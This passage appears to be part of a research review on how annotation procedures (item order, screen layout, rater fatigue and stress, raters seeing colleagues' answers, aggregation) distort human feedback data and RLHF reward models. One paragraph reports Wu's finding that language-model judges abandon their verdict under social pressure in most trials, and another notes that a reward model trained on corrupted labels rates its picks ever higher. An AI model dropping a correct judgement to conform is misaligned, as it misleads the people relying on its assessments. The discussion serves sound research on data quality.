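Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a separate random order, arguing that sequence effects then become independent noise and leave the averages unbiased. This is nearly true in the example with five translations. In a fixed order with contrast, the three equally good translations score 46, 50 and 53 however many people rate them. If each rater gets a new random order, all three average about 49.8. But the best translation averages 93.8 and the worst 16.8, because the best usually follows something worse and the worst usually follows something better. Shuffling therefore still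 widens the gap between them from 70 points to 77, which matters only to developers who use the scores themselves rather than just the ranking.

The shared order also matters less for comparisons of whole translation systems, because each system's sentences appear in many positions. It matters more for scores of single sentences, which researchers use to analyse errors or train automatic measures of translation quality.

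Shuffling can also remove information that annotators need. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) asked workers to rate how positive and how excited people sounded in 2,574 short clips from spoken monologues. Some workers heard each monologue's clips in their original order, and others heard clips from all speakers in random order. Workers who heard the original order gave ratings slightly closer to the speakers' own ratings of their emotions, but agreed less with one another.

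Speakers had rated each monologue as a whole, which may favour workers who heard the clips as a connected story. A collector can avoid choosing between the two orders by shuffling whole monologues between workers while keeping each monologue's clips in order.

### Question order and screen layout

Annotators often answer several questions about the same item, and earlier questions can affect their answers to later ones. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 experiment in which annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

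The order of the questions may not have caused all of this difference. According to slides by Eckman (2022), which seem to describe the same experiment, annotators who began with the offensive language question saw the hate speech question only if they answered yes. They therefore had to say yes twice to label a tweet as hate speech, while those who began with the hate speech question had to say it only once.

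Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which everyone could apply either label to every tweet. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts and collected three annotations per layout for each of 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
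| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

With two screens per tweet, the order of the questions changed the share of hate speech labels by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different samples of tweets, but the rule about who saw the second question probably explains much of the 7.3-point difference.

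The layout made a larger difference than the order. Annotators applied both labels least often when they were on a single screen, perhaps because some annotators stopped after ticking one box. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is the most common layout in practice, since it requires the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they found offensive language less often if they looked for it on the second pass. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch of annotations.

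To see whether these differences affect a trained model, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. They tested every version on labels from all five layouts and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with a label and its accuracy on tweets without it. For offensive language, the version trained on single-screen labels scored 0.772, and the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802. This doesn't show that single-screen labels are worse, because the test set had no independently correct labels and four fifths of its labels came from the other layouts.

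The labels for individual tweets also differed between versions, but the layouts may not have caused all of these differences. With only three annotators per tweet, two groups would often disagree even if they used the same layout. Kern and colleagues could have measured how often by running one layout twice with different annotators.

### Changes in the rater over time

Annotators may also change as they work, whatever order the items come in. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. The group included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Over about four weeks, each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again.

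The annotators applied almost the same number of labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but on average they kept only 65% of each technique's original labels. In the second round they were faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and more certain of their answers. However, their agreement with one another did not increase significantly, and they found the work more demanding.

Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators, especially the experts, became more competent. As evidence, they report that language models did slightly better when they learned from the second set of labels. One model's score rose from 0.521 to 0.536 when it had 30 examples to learn from. But the researchers tested the models on labels that the same people had given to 175 other dialogues between the first and second sets. Those labels, like the second set, came after a session in which the organisers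 answered the annotators' questions. Models that learned from the second set may therefore have matched the test labels better just because the annotators had settled into new habits, whether or not these were more accurate.

The two annotators who repeated part of Gailit and colleagues' task after four months were also inconsistent. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. Most of the repeated texts had originally produced extreme disagreement, so the annotators were probably more consistent on ordinary texts.

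Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could change what raters prefer. Someone who has read many accounts of abuse or suicide might begin to favour answers that offer immediate emotional support. Their model for this is simple. If raters would normally prefer answer A with probability $p_0$, and stress changes that probability by $\delta$ in a fraction $f$ of the comparisons, the recorded share becomes

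$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta.$$

For example, if stress raises the preference for A by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the comparisons, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would not remove the shift, nor would giving each rater a random order if everyone still sees the same amount of distressing material.

The shift raises the gap between the answers' scores in a reward model by about 0.12, and training can then amplify the effect. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, the odds of the trained model giving answer A instead of B grow by a factor of $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

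Shared working conditions would also make the raters' answers less independent. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, all 1,000 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not change its size.

All these values are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from raters, and their evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material. They acknowledge there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. Their planned pilot study would examine the outputs of three versions of one language model. It could show whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether stressed raters caused that style.

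Their most direct prediction is that raters increasingly prefer emotionally validating answers the longer they work with distressing material. AI companies could check this in their own records if they tracked what each rater had seen. But raters who see more distressing material might differ in other ways, or might be given different comparisons to judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore also suggest controlled studies that compare people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, with an ethical review because of the risk to participants.

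## How feedback pipelines for AI expose raters to one another

Working conditions also determine whether raters see one another's answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference labels usually come from paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, who work in managed production systems. The operators of these systems decide whether annotators can talk to each other, whether a colleague reviews their labels, and what happens when two labels differ. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) surveyed well-known papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and found that researchers often explain such decisions only partly or not at all.

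### What raters can see

The best-known case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose training OpenAI described in 2022. According to Coyne, the researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants, and tended to reject those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A reply to one labeller could influence everyone who read it, even if the chat room never showed anyone another person's label. The screening made labels more alike without any contact between labellers, because it favoured people who already judged as the researchers did.

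Anthropic's researchers did almost the opposite in a project of the same year. They let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by agreement, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. But they also kept a Slack chat channel to discuss hard cases. Coyne objects that this diluted the workers' judgements with the researchers' own, but accepts that the project may have needed it.

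*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper investigation by Varsha Bansal into contractors who rate Google's AI search summaries and the output of its chatbot, Gemini. One anonymous worker, hired in spring 2024, described comparing two answers to a prompt. After raters submitted their ratings, others received the same cases, and those who disagreed held "consensus meetings". In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, a sociologist, told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway such decisions.

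It is unclear from the article whether the second rater could see the first rating. If not, this procedure is blind collection followed by live discussion, and the company could have kept both original answers. If so, it is sequential collection with visible ratings, followed by a discussion. One worker's account is also not enough to establish how often raters bully each other. Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

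Other conditions that the raters described would make it tempting to copy a colleague's answer wherever it is visible. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, although she sometimes had to read and check more than 500 words per response. From December 2024, contractors working on Gemini could no longer skip prompts that were outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. A rater who has to judge an answer about astrophysics without knowing the subject has good reason to follow a colleague. In Mayer and Heck's experiments on sequential collaboration, by contrast, someone who knew little could leave an entry unchanged.

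Chatbot users supply comparisons too. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show a screen where ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two replies, and they presume that OpenAI uses such choices to train reward models. A user answering in a private chat probably knows nothing about other people's choices.

Public votes are harder to classify. Arena publishes a ranking based on earlier votes. A visitor who recognises an unnamed model by its style could be influenced by its rank, even without seeing any votes on the two answers being compared. On Polis, a platform for public consultations, people vote on short statements by other participants, so they encounter other people's views even if they can't see how others voted.

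Some projects deliberately expose people to other views. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes six "Global Dialogues", in which more than 10,000 people from over 70 countries discussed what they want from AI. The organisation wants judgements that people form after facing trade-offs and disagreement. It lists Meta and Cohere among the companies that have used the results. It does not specify what participants see before each vote, so the dialogues could use various combinations of blind answers, revision rounds and live discussion.

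Nobody seems to have measured how much seeing other people's choices changes preference labels. A limited search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no experiment that randomly assigned people to compare AI answers either blind or with others' choices visible. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. In one experiment, Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators adopted most of the labels a language model suggested. Such work makes it easy to predict the direction of the effect, but not its size.

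### Why agreement is a poor quality check

People who collect labels often judge them by how well raters agree, but this check is misleading when raters copy one another. Suppose three raters decide which of two translations is more faithful, and each is right 80% of the time. If they answer without seeing each other's answers and their errors are independent, any two of them are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. The majority is right when all three are right (51.2%) or exactly two are (38.4%), for a total of 89.6% of items.

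Now let the second and third raters see the first answer. Each copies it half the time and otherwise judges independently. Each then agrees with the first rater on $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.68 = 84\%$ of items. When the first rater is right, each of the others is right 90% of the time, and the majority fails only if both are wrong, which happens in 1% of such cases. When the first rater is wrong, each of the others is right only 40% of the time, and both are right in just 16% of cases. The majority's accuracy is therefore

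$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.16 = 82.4\%.$$

| | Blind | Second and third raters copy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with the first rater | 68% | 84% |
| Items on which all three agree | 52% | 72% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 89.6% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 98.5% | 90% |

The raters' higher agreement makes the labels look better, although they are worse. A collector who assumed these raters were independent would infer from their 84% agreement that each is right about 91% of the time and that their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement does not reveal the problem. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement expected from guessing, also rises, from 0.36 to 0.68, if each translation is the better one equally often.

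Other checks fail as well. Test items with known answers don't expose copying if the collector scores raters one at a time, because each is still right 80% of the time. Keeping only unanimous items lets through far more errors, since copying raises the share of unanimous answers that are wrong from one in 65 to one in ten. OpenAI's researchers used a threshold of 75% for raters' agreement with them. A collector who applied that threshold to agreement between colleagues would reject the independent rater and keep the one who copies.

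### What a reward model learns from copied labels

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for whether a rater copied a label. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method in which every label raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, regardless of whose judgement the label reflects.

The effect of copying depends on which labels the developers use. If they train on the three raters' majority votes, and all comparisons are alike, the fitted gap between the better and the worse translation falls from about 2.15 to 1.54. If they train on every vote separately, the gap stays at about 1.39, because 80% of the votes are still right. But with this much copying, three votes contain about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, so a developer would overestimate how much data the model had learned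 from.

In the earlier example of herding, the gap grew because followers moved towards the more popular answer. Here, followers copy one colleague who is no more accurate than they are, so that colleague's mistakes spread.

Habits would spread in the same way. The first rater's judgement now determines their own vote and, on average, half of each colleague's, which adds up to two of the three votes. A first rater who likes long answers regardless of quality would therefore have twice the influence they would have under blind collection. These habits may partly cancel if different people go first on different items, but if one senior rater always goes first, the reward model will learn that person's taste.

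Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's published comparisons after swapping a random share of the labels. With 10% of labels swapped, pairwise accuracy (the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher) fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the two answers' scores was more sensitive, halving at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

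These two results are compatible because random swaps shrink every gap between the answers' scores but do not reverse it until half the labels are wrong. Pairwise accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so it barely changes as the gaps shrink.

Errors on close comparisons did the most damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps, hardly any signal remained, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters probably defer to a colleague most readily when two answers are hard to tell apart, so copying could cause errors on the comparisons where they do the most harm. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to errors, but it doesn't show how many errors copying would cause, because Wu swapped the labels rather than having people copy them.

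Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. When half the labels had been swapped, a model trained on the original labels rated the picks no better than random ones, as expected, because labels swapped half the time contain no information. But the damaged model's own scores for its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from. This should worry developers, who could mistake the rise for progress. The highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of eight even if the scores are meaningless.

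Min and colleagues look for harmful labels by estimating how much each training comparison contributes to a reward model's errors on a small set of trusted comparisons. People examined 100 of Anthropic's comparisons that the method had flagged and judged 47 to be mislabelled. Because the method picked suspicious cases, this is not the error rate of the whole dataset. If the trusted labels came from raters who had copied each other, the method could also treat their shared mistakes as correct.

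Using language models as judges would not remove the problem. Wu had models choose between two answers, then applied explicit social pressure to switch. Among the thirteen models in this comparison, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A pipeline that shows one model another's verdict before it judges may therefore need the same precautions as one with human raters.

### Three roles for annotators

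The three-rater example assumes that one translation really is better. In other tasks, whether raters should be independent depends on what developers want from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, so that their decision counts because they represent the public, even if no correct answer exists.

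Coyne is mainly concerned with independence from the designers. The same distinctions also help to decide whether annotators should be independent of one another:

| Role | Independence from designers | Independence from other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Unwanted | Needed only to check consistency |
| Evidence about facts | Wanted | Wanted, at least for the first answer |
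| Evidence about a community's views | Wanted | Wanted, because the split of opinion is the result |
| Authority | Essential | Not always wanted |

Annotators whose job is to extend the designers' judgement should answer as the designers would. InstructGPT's chat room helps with this, because a researcher's reply brings labellers closer to the standard they are supposed to apply. Interface design can also steer people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines how it can lead them to state preferences in the form that a training method assumes, though in tasks that involve series of decisions rather than chatbot answers. Copying a colleague doesn't help, since the colleague may have misunderstood the designers. Agreement between two labels is evidence of a shared understanding only if neither annotator saw the other's label.

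For factual questions, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, a second annotator is useful because they may catch what the first one missed. Coyne suggests that a simple majority may be defensible here because of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added if each voter is more often right than wrong. The theorem in its basic form also requires independent votes. Discussion can still help after everyone has answered, as it did when Ho and Yin's workers explained to each other how to tell huskies from malamutes.

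If the question is whether a community finds a phrase offensive and 60% say yes, that percentage is the answer, and the other 40% are not mistaken. Coyne therefore advises developers to record percentages for such questions and not to judge quality by how much annotators agree. Social influence among annotators would distort those percentages.

Independence between annotators matters least when their role is authority. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature", and legislators are supposed to listen to each other. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That question is partly factual, but Coyne argues that the decision to refuse needs democratic input. A group might reasonably debate it before voting. But if the loudest member decides the outcome, the group no longer represents the people it was drawn from, so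 a consensus meeting like the one Google's contractor described would be a poor model.

Mixing the roles can defeat a pipeline's purpose, as when developers who want to learn a community's standards dismiss annotators for disagreeing with the designers. Coyne also warns that vague instructions leave annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own conscience. OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" did not settle this. Annotators who don't know which standard applies have one more reason to look at what colleagues did.

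Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own pipeline. Designers would judge tone, experts would provide evidence on medical facts, and a representative sample would rate offensiveness. This is a philosophical argument based largely on a few published papers, most of them from 2022 or earlier, so it can't show how common the confusion is today. But it explains why no single rule about whether raters see one another's answers fits every kind of feedback.

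### The case for deliberation as feedback

Hiding raters' answers from one another is useful only if the raters have opinions to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions of value without holding an opinion, or form one from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any annotators would reverse some close votes, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency was skewed in one direction, so it would not average out.

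Wu's experiment with people also suggests that preferences between AI answers can be shallow. Fifty participants chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many gave reasons that fitted the wrong answer. This doesn't prove that their choices were arbitrary, because they had no reason to suspect a trick and could no longer see the two answers side by side. But raters who can't recall which answer they preferred are unlikely to defend it for long when they meet to discuss it.

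Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, propose that developers learn from communities whose members already discuss shared problems. They object that ordinary preference collection has people judge outputs outside the situations in which they would use them. They also object that it treats a single answer as permanent, although people often revise their criteria as they see more outputs, and that it averages conflicting preferences into a compromise that may suit nobody.

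One of their examples is a hypothetical extension of Project Sidewalk, in which volunteers record obstacles on pavements. An AI assistant rates how serious each obstacle is, and some volunteers keep changing its ratings for uneven paving. In a discussion thread, they discover that they are thinking of different mobility aids. The researchers then consider separate severity ratings for different aids. A majority vote or an average of blind ratings would not have revealed that the volunteers had different aids in mind.

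In another invented case, members of a mental health forum disagree about which topics are harmful. Through discussion, they agree to put warnings on posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harmful behaviour now, without having to settle their original disagreement.

These cases show that deliberation can change the categories themselves, which a better average can't do, and that people can then apply the new categories blind. This answers part of the objection from herding experiments, which measured influence on answers to a fixed question. For the same reason, Zent and colleagues treat lasting disagreement as useful information and don't expect every discussion to end in consensus.

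Zent and colleagues support their proposal mostly with hypothetical examples in which the discussion uncovers the right distinction, but real discussions may not. Real forums often display votes and rank comments by them, and Glenski and Weninger found that a single random down-vote could lower a Reddit comment's score. The members who write most may also differ from those who only read. A developer who treats a thread's outcome as the community's view may therefore be learning the views of members who commented early or frequently.

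Reports of consensus raise a similar difficulty. The Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the United States and found over 70% consensus across political groups on what counts as political bias in AI. The participants may have already agreed, or the process may have led them to agree. Either kind of consensus could be a good basis for an evaluation, but researchers would need answers recorded before the process to know which one they had.

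### How aggregation changes the trained model

Developers who collect several people's ratings of the same output must decide what to do when the raters disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how this decision affects a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

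The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models of different sizes. They trained the models with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the average change in the toxicity of the models' output, compared with the same models before training:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
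|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating. They conclude that disagreement between raters is informative and that discarding it weakens training. The amount of data could also explain the result, and their main text reports no control for it. Keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many ratings as using one per response, while requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the responses.

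The comparison between averages and majorities is fairer, because both methods produce at most one label per response. Averaging still did much better. If three people rate a response 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so the average reflects some of the third person's concern. But with three raters and five options, many responses have no majority, and the result may depend on how the researchers handled those cases.

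Finer scales helped too. Training on the original five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 after the researchers merged them into three options and 0.198 with two. The two-option version left out neutral ratings, so it also contained less data. In all these tests, the researchers measured toxicity with GPT-4o-mini, a language model whose scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time. A method could lower toxicity while still misrepresenting what some raters wanted.

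Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic output than models trained on men's. If raters could see earlier ratings, the trained model's output might therefore depend on whether a man or a woman rated each response first.

Ali and colleagues collected the ratings independently, so their study does not test what happens when raters see one another's answers. But copying would remove the disagreement that their five methods handle differently. If a third rater sees two ratings of 2 and changes their 5 to match, all five methods give the model a 2, and a developer who later decides to preserve disagreement will find none in the data.

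## Designing and auditing a collection of human feedback

If a collector stores only the answers that raters gave after seeing a colleague's, their blind answers can't be recovered. The important choices therefore come before rating starts, and the first is what the answers are for.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive datasets, which survey what individual annotators believe, from prescriptive ones, which apply a single belief, written into the guidelines, to every item. They advise dataset creators to aim for one or the other and to document how people annotated the data. Collectors of human feedback sometimes instead want the view that a group reaches after its members have heard one another's reasons.

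The purpose of the collection determines how to handle disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal if annotators had to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Discussion can remove signal as well as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements in real preference data to factors other than simple noise, such as underspecified tasks or differences in answer style.

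| Purpose | Collection | Reason | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate label | Blind answers, then live discussion of disagreements | Raters can catch each other's mistakes | Raters must be available at the same time | Everyone shares a mistake, so nobody discusses it |
| The spread of opinion | Blind answers only | Contact between raters can change the split | Many raters per item | The raters don't resemble the people whose opinion matters |
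| A considered group view | Blind answers, discussion in several separate groups, then a private vote | People can weigh reasons, and several groups show how far the result depends on who took part | Recruiting and running the groups | Confident members decide for the rest |

Revision rounds suit numerical estimates when raters can't meet, though the gains are modest. Showing people earlier judgements in sequence makes sense when they are correcting a shared entry or searching through more material than any one person wants to read, but raters comparing two model answers do neither.

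Measuring the spread of opinion on a single item takes many raters. If 60% of the public prefers answer A, three blind raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, and the standard error of the estimated share is 28 percentage points. With 50 raters, it is about 7 points, but 3,000 judgements would then cover only 60 pairs of answers. Three raters per pair are enough only if developers pool many similar pairs, as they do when they train a reward model.

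### One thousand comparisons, three raters each

Suppose developers have 1,000 pairs of model answers to factual questions and can pay three raters to judge each pair. They could proceed as follows:

1. Give each rater the pairs in a separate random order, and randomise which answer appears on the left.
2. Collect three blind answers per pair. Store each one with the rater's identity, the time, its place in the rater's queue and a record of what was on the screen.
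3. When the raters have finished the whole batch, send the pairs with split votes to discussion. Send a random sample of the unanimous pairs to an expert.
4. After each discussion, have the raters answer again in private. Store these answers separately and never overwrite the blind ones.
5. Train the model on the set of answers chosen before the collection began.

Holding discussion until the batch is finished keeps talk about one pair from influencing blind answers to the next. Random order matters because hiding votes does not remove every shared influence. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Effects of social influence in peer online recommendation*, found that an item's position and quality affected what people recommended more than social influence did. It also helps to record who gave each label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that labels from individual annotators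 let reward models represent a range of preferences, and that information about the annotators lets developers reweight an unbalanced sample.

If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, about 480 of the 1,000 pairs will produce a split vote. The majority will be wrong on 104 pairs, including 96 of the splits. Discussing only the splits therefore covers nearly all the errors with about half as many discussions.

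But the majority is right on the other 384 splits, and discussion can make those labels wrong. Discussion improves the labels overall only if it overturns wrong majorities at more than four times the rate it overturns right ones. If it overturns half of the wrong majorities and 5% of the right ones, errors fall from 104 to about 75.

The time needed depends on the task. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that a professional annotator compares about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. At that pace, 3,000 judgements take 600 hours, though comparing two answers should be quicker. Five minutes of discussion per split would add 120 hours of raters' time. The developers could instead have two more raters judge each split blind, which would take 192 hours and reduce the errors to about 58. Under these assumptions, both methods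 remove about one error for every four hours of work.

Extra votes cast without seeing other raters' answers lose their advantage when raters share a mistake. In Ho and Yin's study, discussion helped workers tell huskies from malamutes, but collecting more labels didn't. An expert should also check some of the pairs on which raters were unanimous, because they may all have made the same mistake. If errors were independent, a sample of 50 such pairs would contain about one wrong answer. If the expert finds five, the raters probably share a misunderstanding that they would never uncover by discussing only the pairs they disagreed on.

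Some teams already use parts of this procedure. In the *Cheems* project, two annotators work independently and must reach 90% agreement. They discuss discrepancies, which they must settle by the guidelines rather than personal judgement, and pass unresolved cases to other teams. This suits a prescriptive dataset but would be a poor way to measure opinion.

To build *DeepResearch RewardBench*, a test of how well reward models judge long research reports, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models produce the first labels by scoring reports against detailed criteria. Evaluators who held or were studying for doctorates then compared the reports, and the researchers removed cases in which people disagreed completely with the AI scores. This filter raises agreement between people and the labels whether or not the labels are accurate, and the removed cases may have been the hardest in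 the test. In a procedure like this, people should judge before they see the AI's scores, since suggested labels can sway them.

For factual pairs, developers should normally train on the judgements revised after discussion, provided that discussion improves accuracy on items with known answers. For pairs that are a matter of taste, they should train on the blind judgements made before discussion. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer in each pair, three annotators judge each pair, and the lone dissenter gives way after every split vote. The recorded preference rises to 89.6%, and the fitted gap between the two answers' scores grows from 1.39 to 2.15, although nobody's taste has changed. Discussing these pairs may still be worthwhile, because it can reveal an ambiguous prompt or guideline that the developers should rewrite.

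### When a sequence is unavoidable

Volunteers on a public site arrive at different times, and moderators often share one queue. The site can still hide everyone else's answers until a person has given their own, as Estimize did with its forecasts. This keeps the answers blind without making anyone wait.

If earlier answers on an open forum can't be hidden, showing only the latest few is safer than showing a running total, judging by Simoiu and colleagues' results. Varying who goes first also keeps one person's habits from dominating the dataset, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate, because each item still depends too heavily on whoever answers it first.

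Raters should also be able to abstain, as contributors can in sequential collaboration. The form needs separate options for "I can't tell" and "the answers are equally good", because a rater who chooses the second has made a judgement that belongs in the data.

### Voting order by ability

A collector who knows how able the raters are could choose the order deliberately. Alpern and Chen (2021), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, analyse three experts who decide by majority between two equally likely options, A and B. Each expert receives private evidence between −1 and 1. Positive values favour A, negative values favour B, and values near zero hardly favour either. For an expert of ability $a$, which runs from 0 to 1, the evidence points the right way with probability

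$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a}{4}.$$

Even the most able expert would be right only 75% of the time when judging alone. All the experts know one another's abilities, and each votes for the option that seems more likely given their own evidence and the earlier votes.

Alpern and Chen prove that the best voting order for three experts is always median ability first, then highest, then lowest. If the ablest expert votes first, the others may just follow, and a second voter with half the first voter's ability or less always follows. If the ablest expert votes last, the other two may already have settled the result. Putting the ablest expert second avoids both problems and lets that expert use the first vote when their own evidence is weak.

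Their formulas give these results for experts with abilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Procedure | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Median, highest, lowest | 75.0% |
| Highest, median, lowest | 73.8% |
| Blind vote | 72.0% |
| Lowest, median, highest | 70.2% |

When experts vote in sequence, making an early voter more able can make the majority less accurate. With abilities of 0, 0.05 and 0.9, voting in that order, the majority is right 61.9% of the time. Raising the first voter's ability to 0.1 lowers this to 52.5%, because the second voter now copies the first and the ablest expert's vote can no longer change the result.

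Whether experts are more reliable voting in sequence or voting blind depends on how much their abilities differ. When they are ranked from least to most able, blind voting is at least as reliable if each expert has at least six sevenths of the next one's ability. If each expert is at least a third more able than the one before, voting in the best order is at least as reliable as voting blind.

For larger groups, Alpern and Chen rely on simulations. They suggest starting with the median expert, followed by the above-median experts in ascending order of ability and then the below-median experts in descending order. With five experts of abilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the group was right 77.0% of the time in this order, compared with 71.5% when the experts went from least to most able.

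This seems to conflict with Bikhchandani and colleagues' advice to let the least accurate people go first, but they studied sequences in which an accurate person who goes late can still inform everyone who follows. In a majority vote among three people, the outcome may be settled before that person votes.

Alpern and Chen's result gives collectors little reason to have experts vote in turn and see earlier votes. A collector who knows the experts' abilities could instead ask each expert for a blind answer and the strength of their evidence, then combine the responses by Bayes' rule. In the example with abilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the combined answer would be right about 76.5% of the time, and no voting order can do better. Real raters may misjudge the strength of their evidence, but they may also misjudge how much to trust an earlier vote. The model also assumes that the experts' evidence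 is independent and that the question has a right answer, and Alpern and Chen did not test it on people. The experts' abilities may be hard to know and, as in Becker and colleagues' networks, may not carry over from one kind of question to another.

### An audit with random assignment

A collector can measure how much raters copy each other by randomly assigning items to two conditions. For example, raters could judge 200 pairs of answers without seeing each other's judgements. For another 200 pairs, the second and third raters would see the first rater's judgement. Every rater would work in both conditions, so differences in skill couldn't explain any difference between the conditions.

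To count each pair only once, the collector compares the first rater's answer with that of one randomly chosen colleague. If they agree on 68% of the blind pairs and 84% of the visible ones, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68\times0.32}{200}+\frac{0.84\times0.16}{200}}\approx0.042.$$

The rise of 0.16 is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The uncertainty is larger if only a few raters gave all the ratings, because one person who copies everything would affect many pairs.

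The same figures give a rough estimate of how much raters copied. If raters copy a share $c$ of the time and otherwise judge independently, agreement should be $c+(1-c)\times0.68$. Setting this equal to 0.84 gives $c=0.5$.

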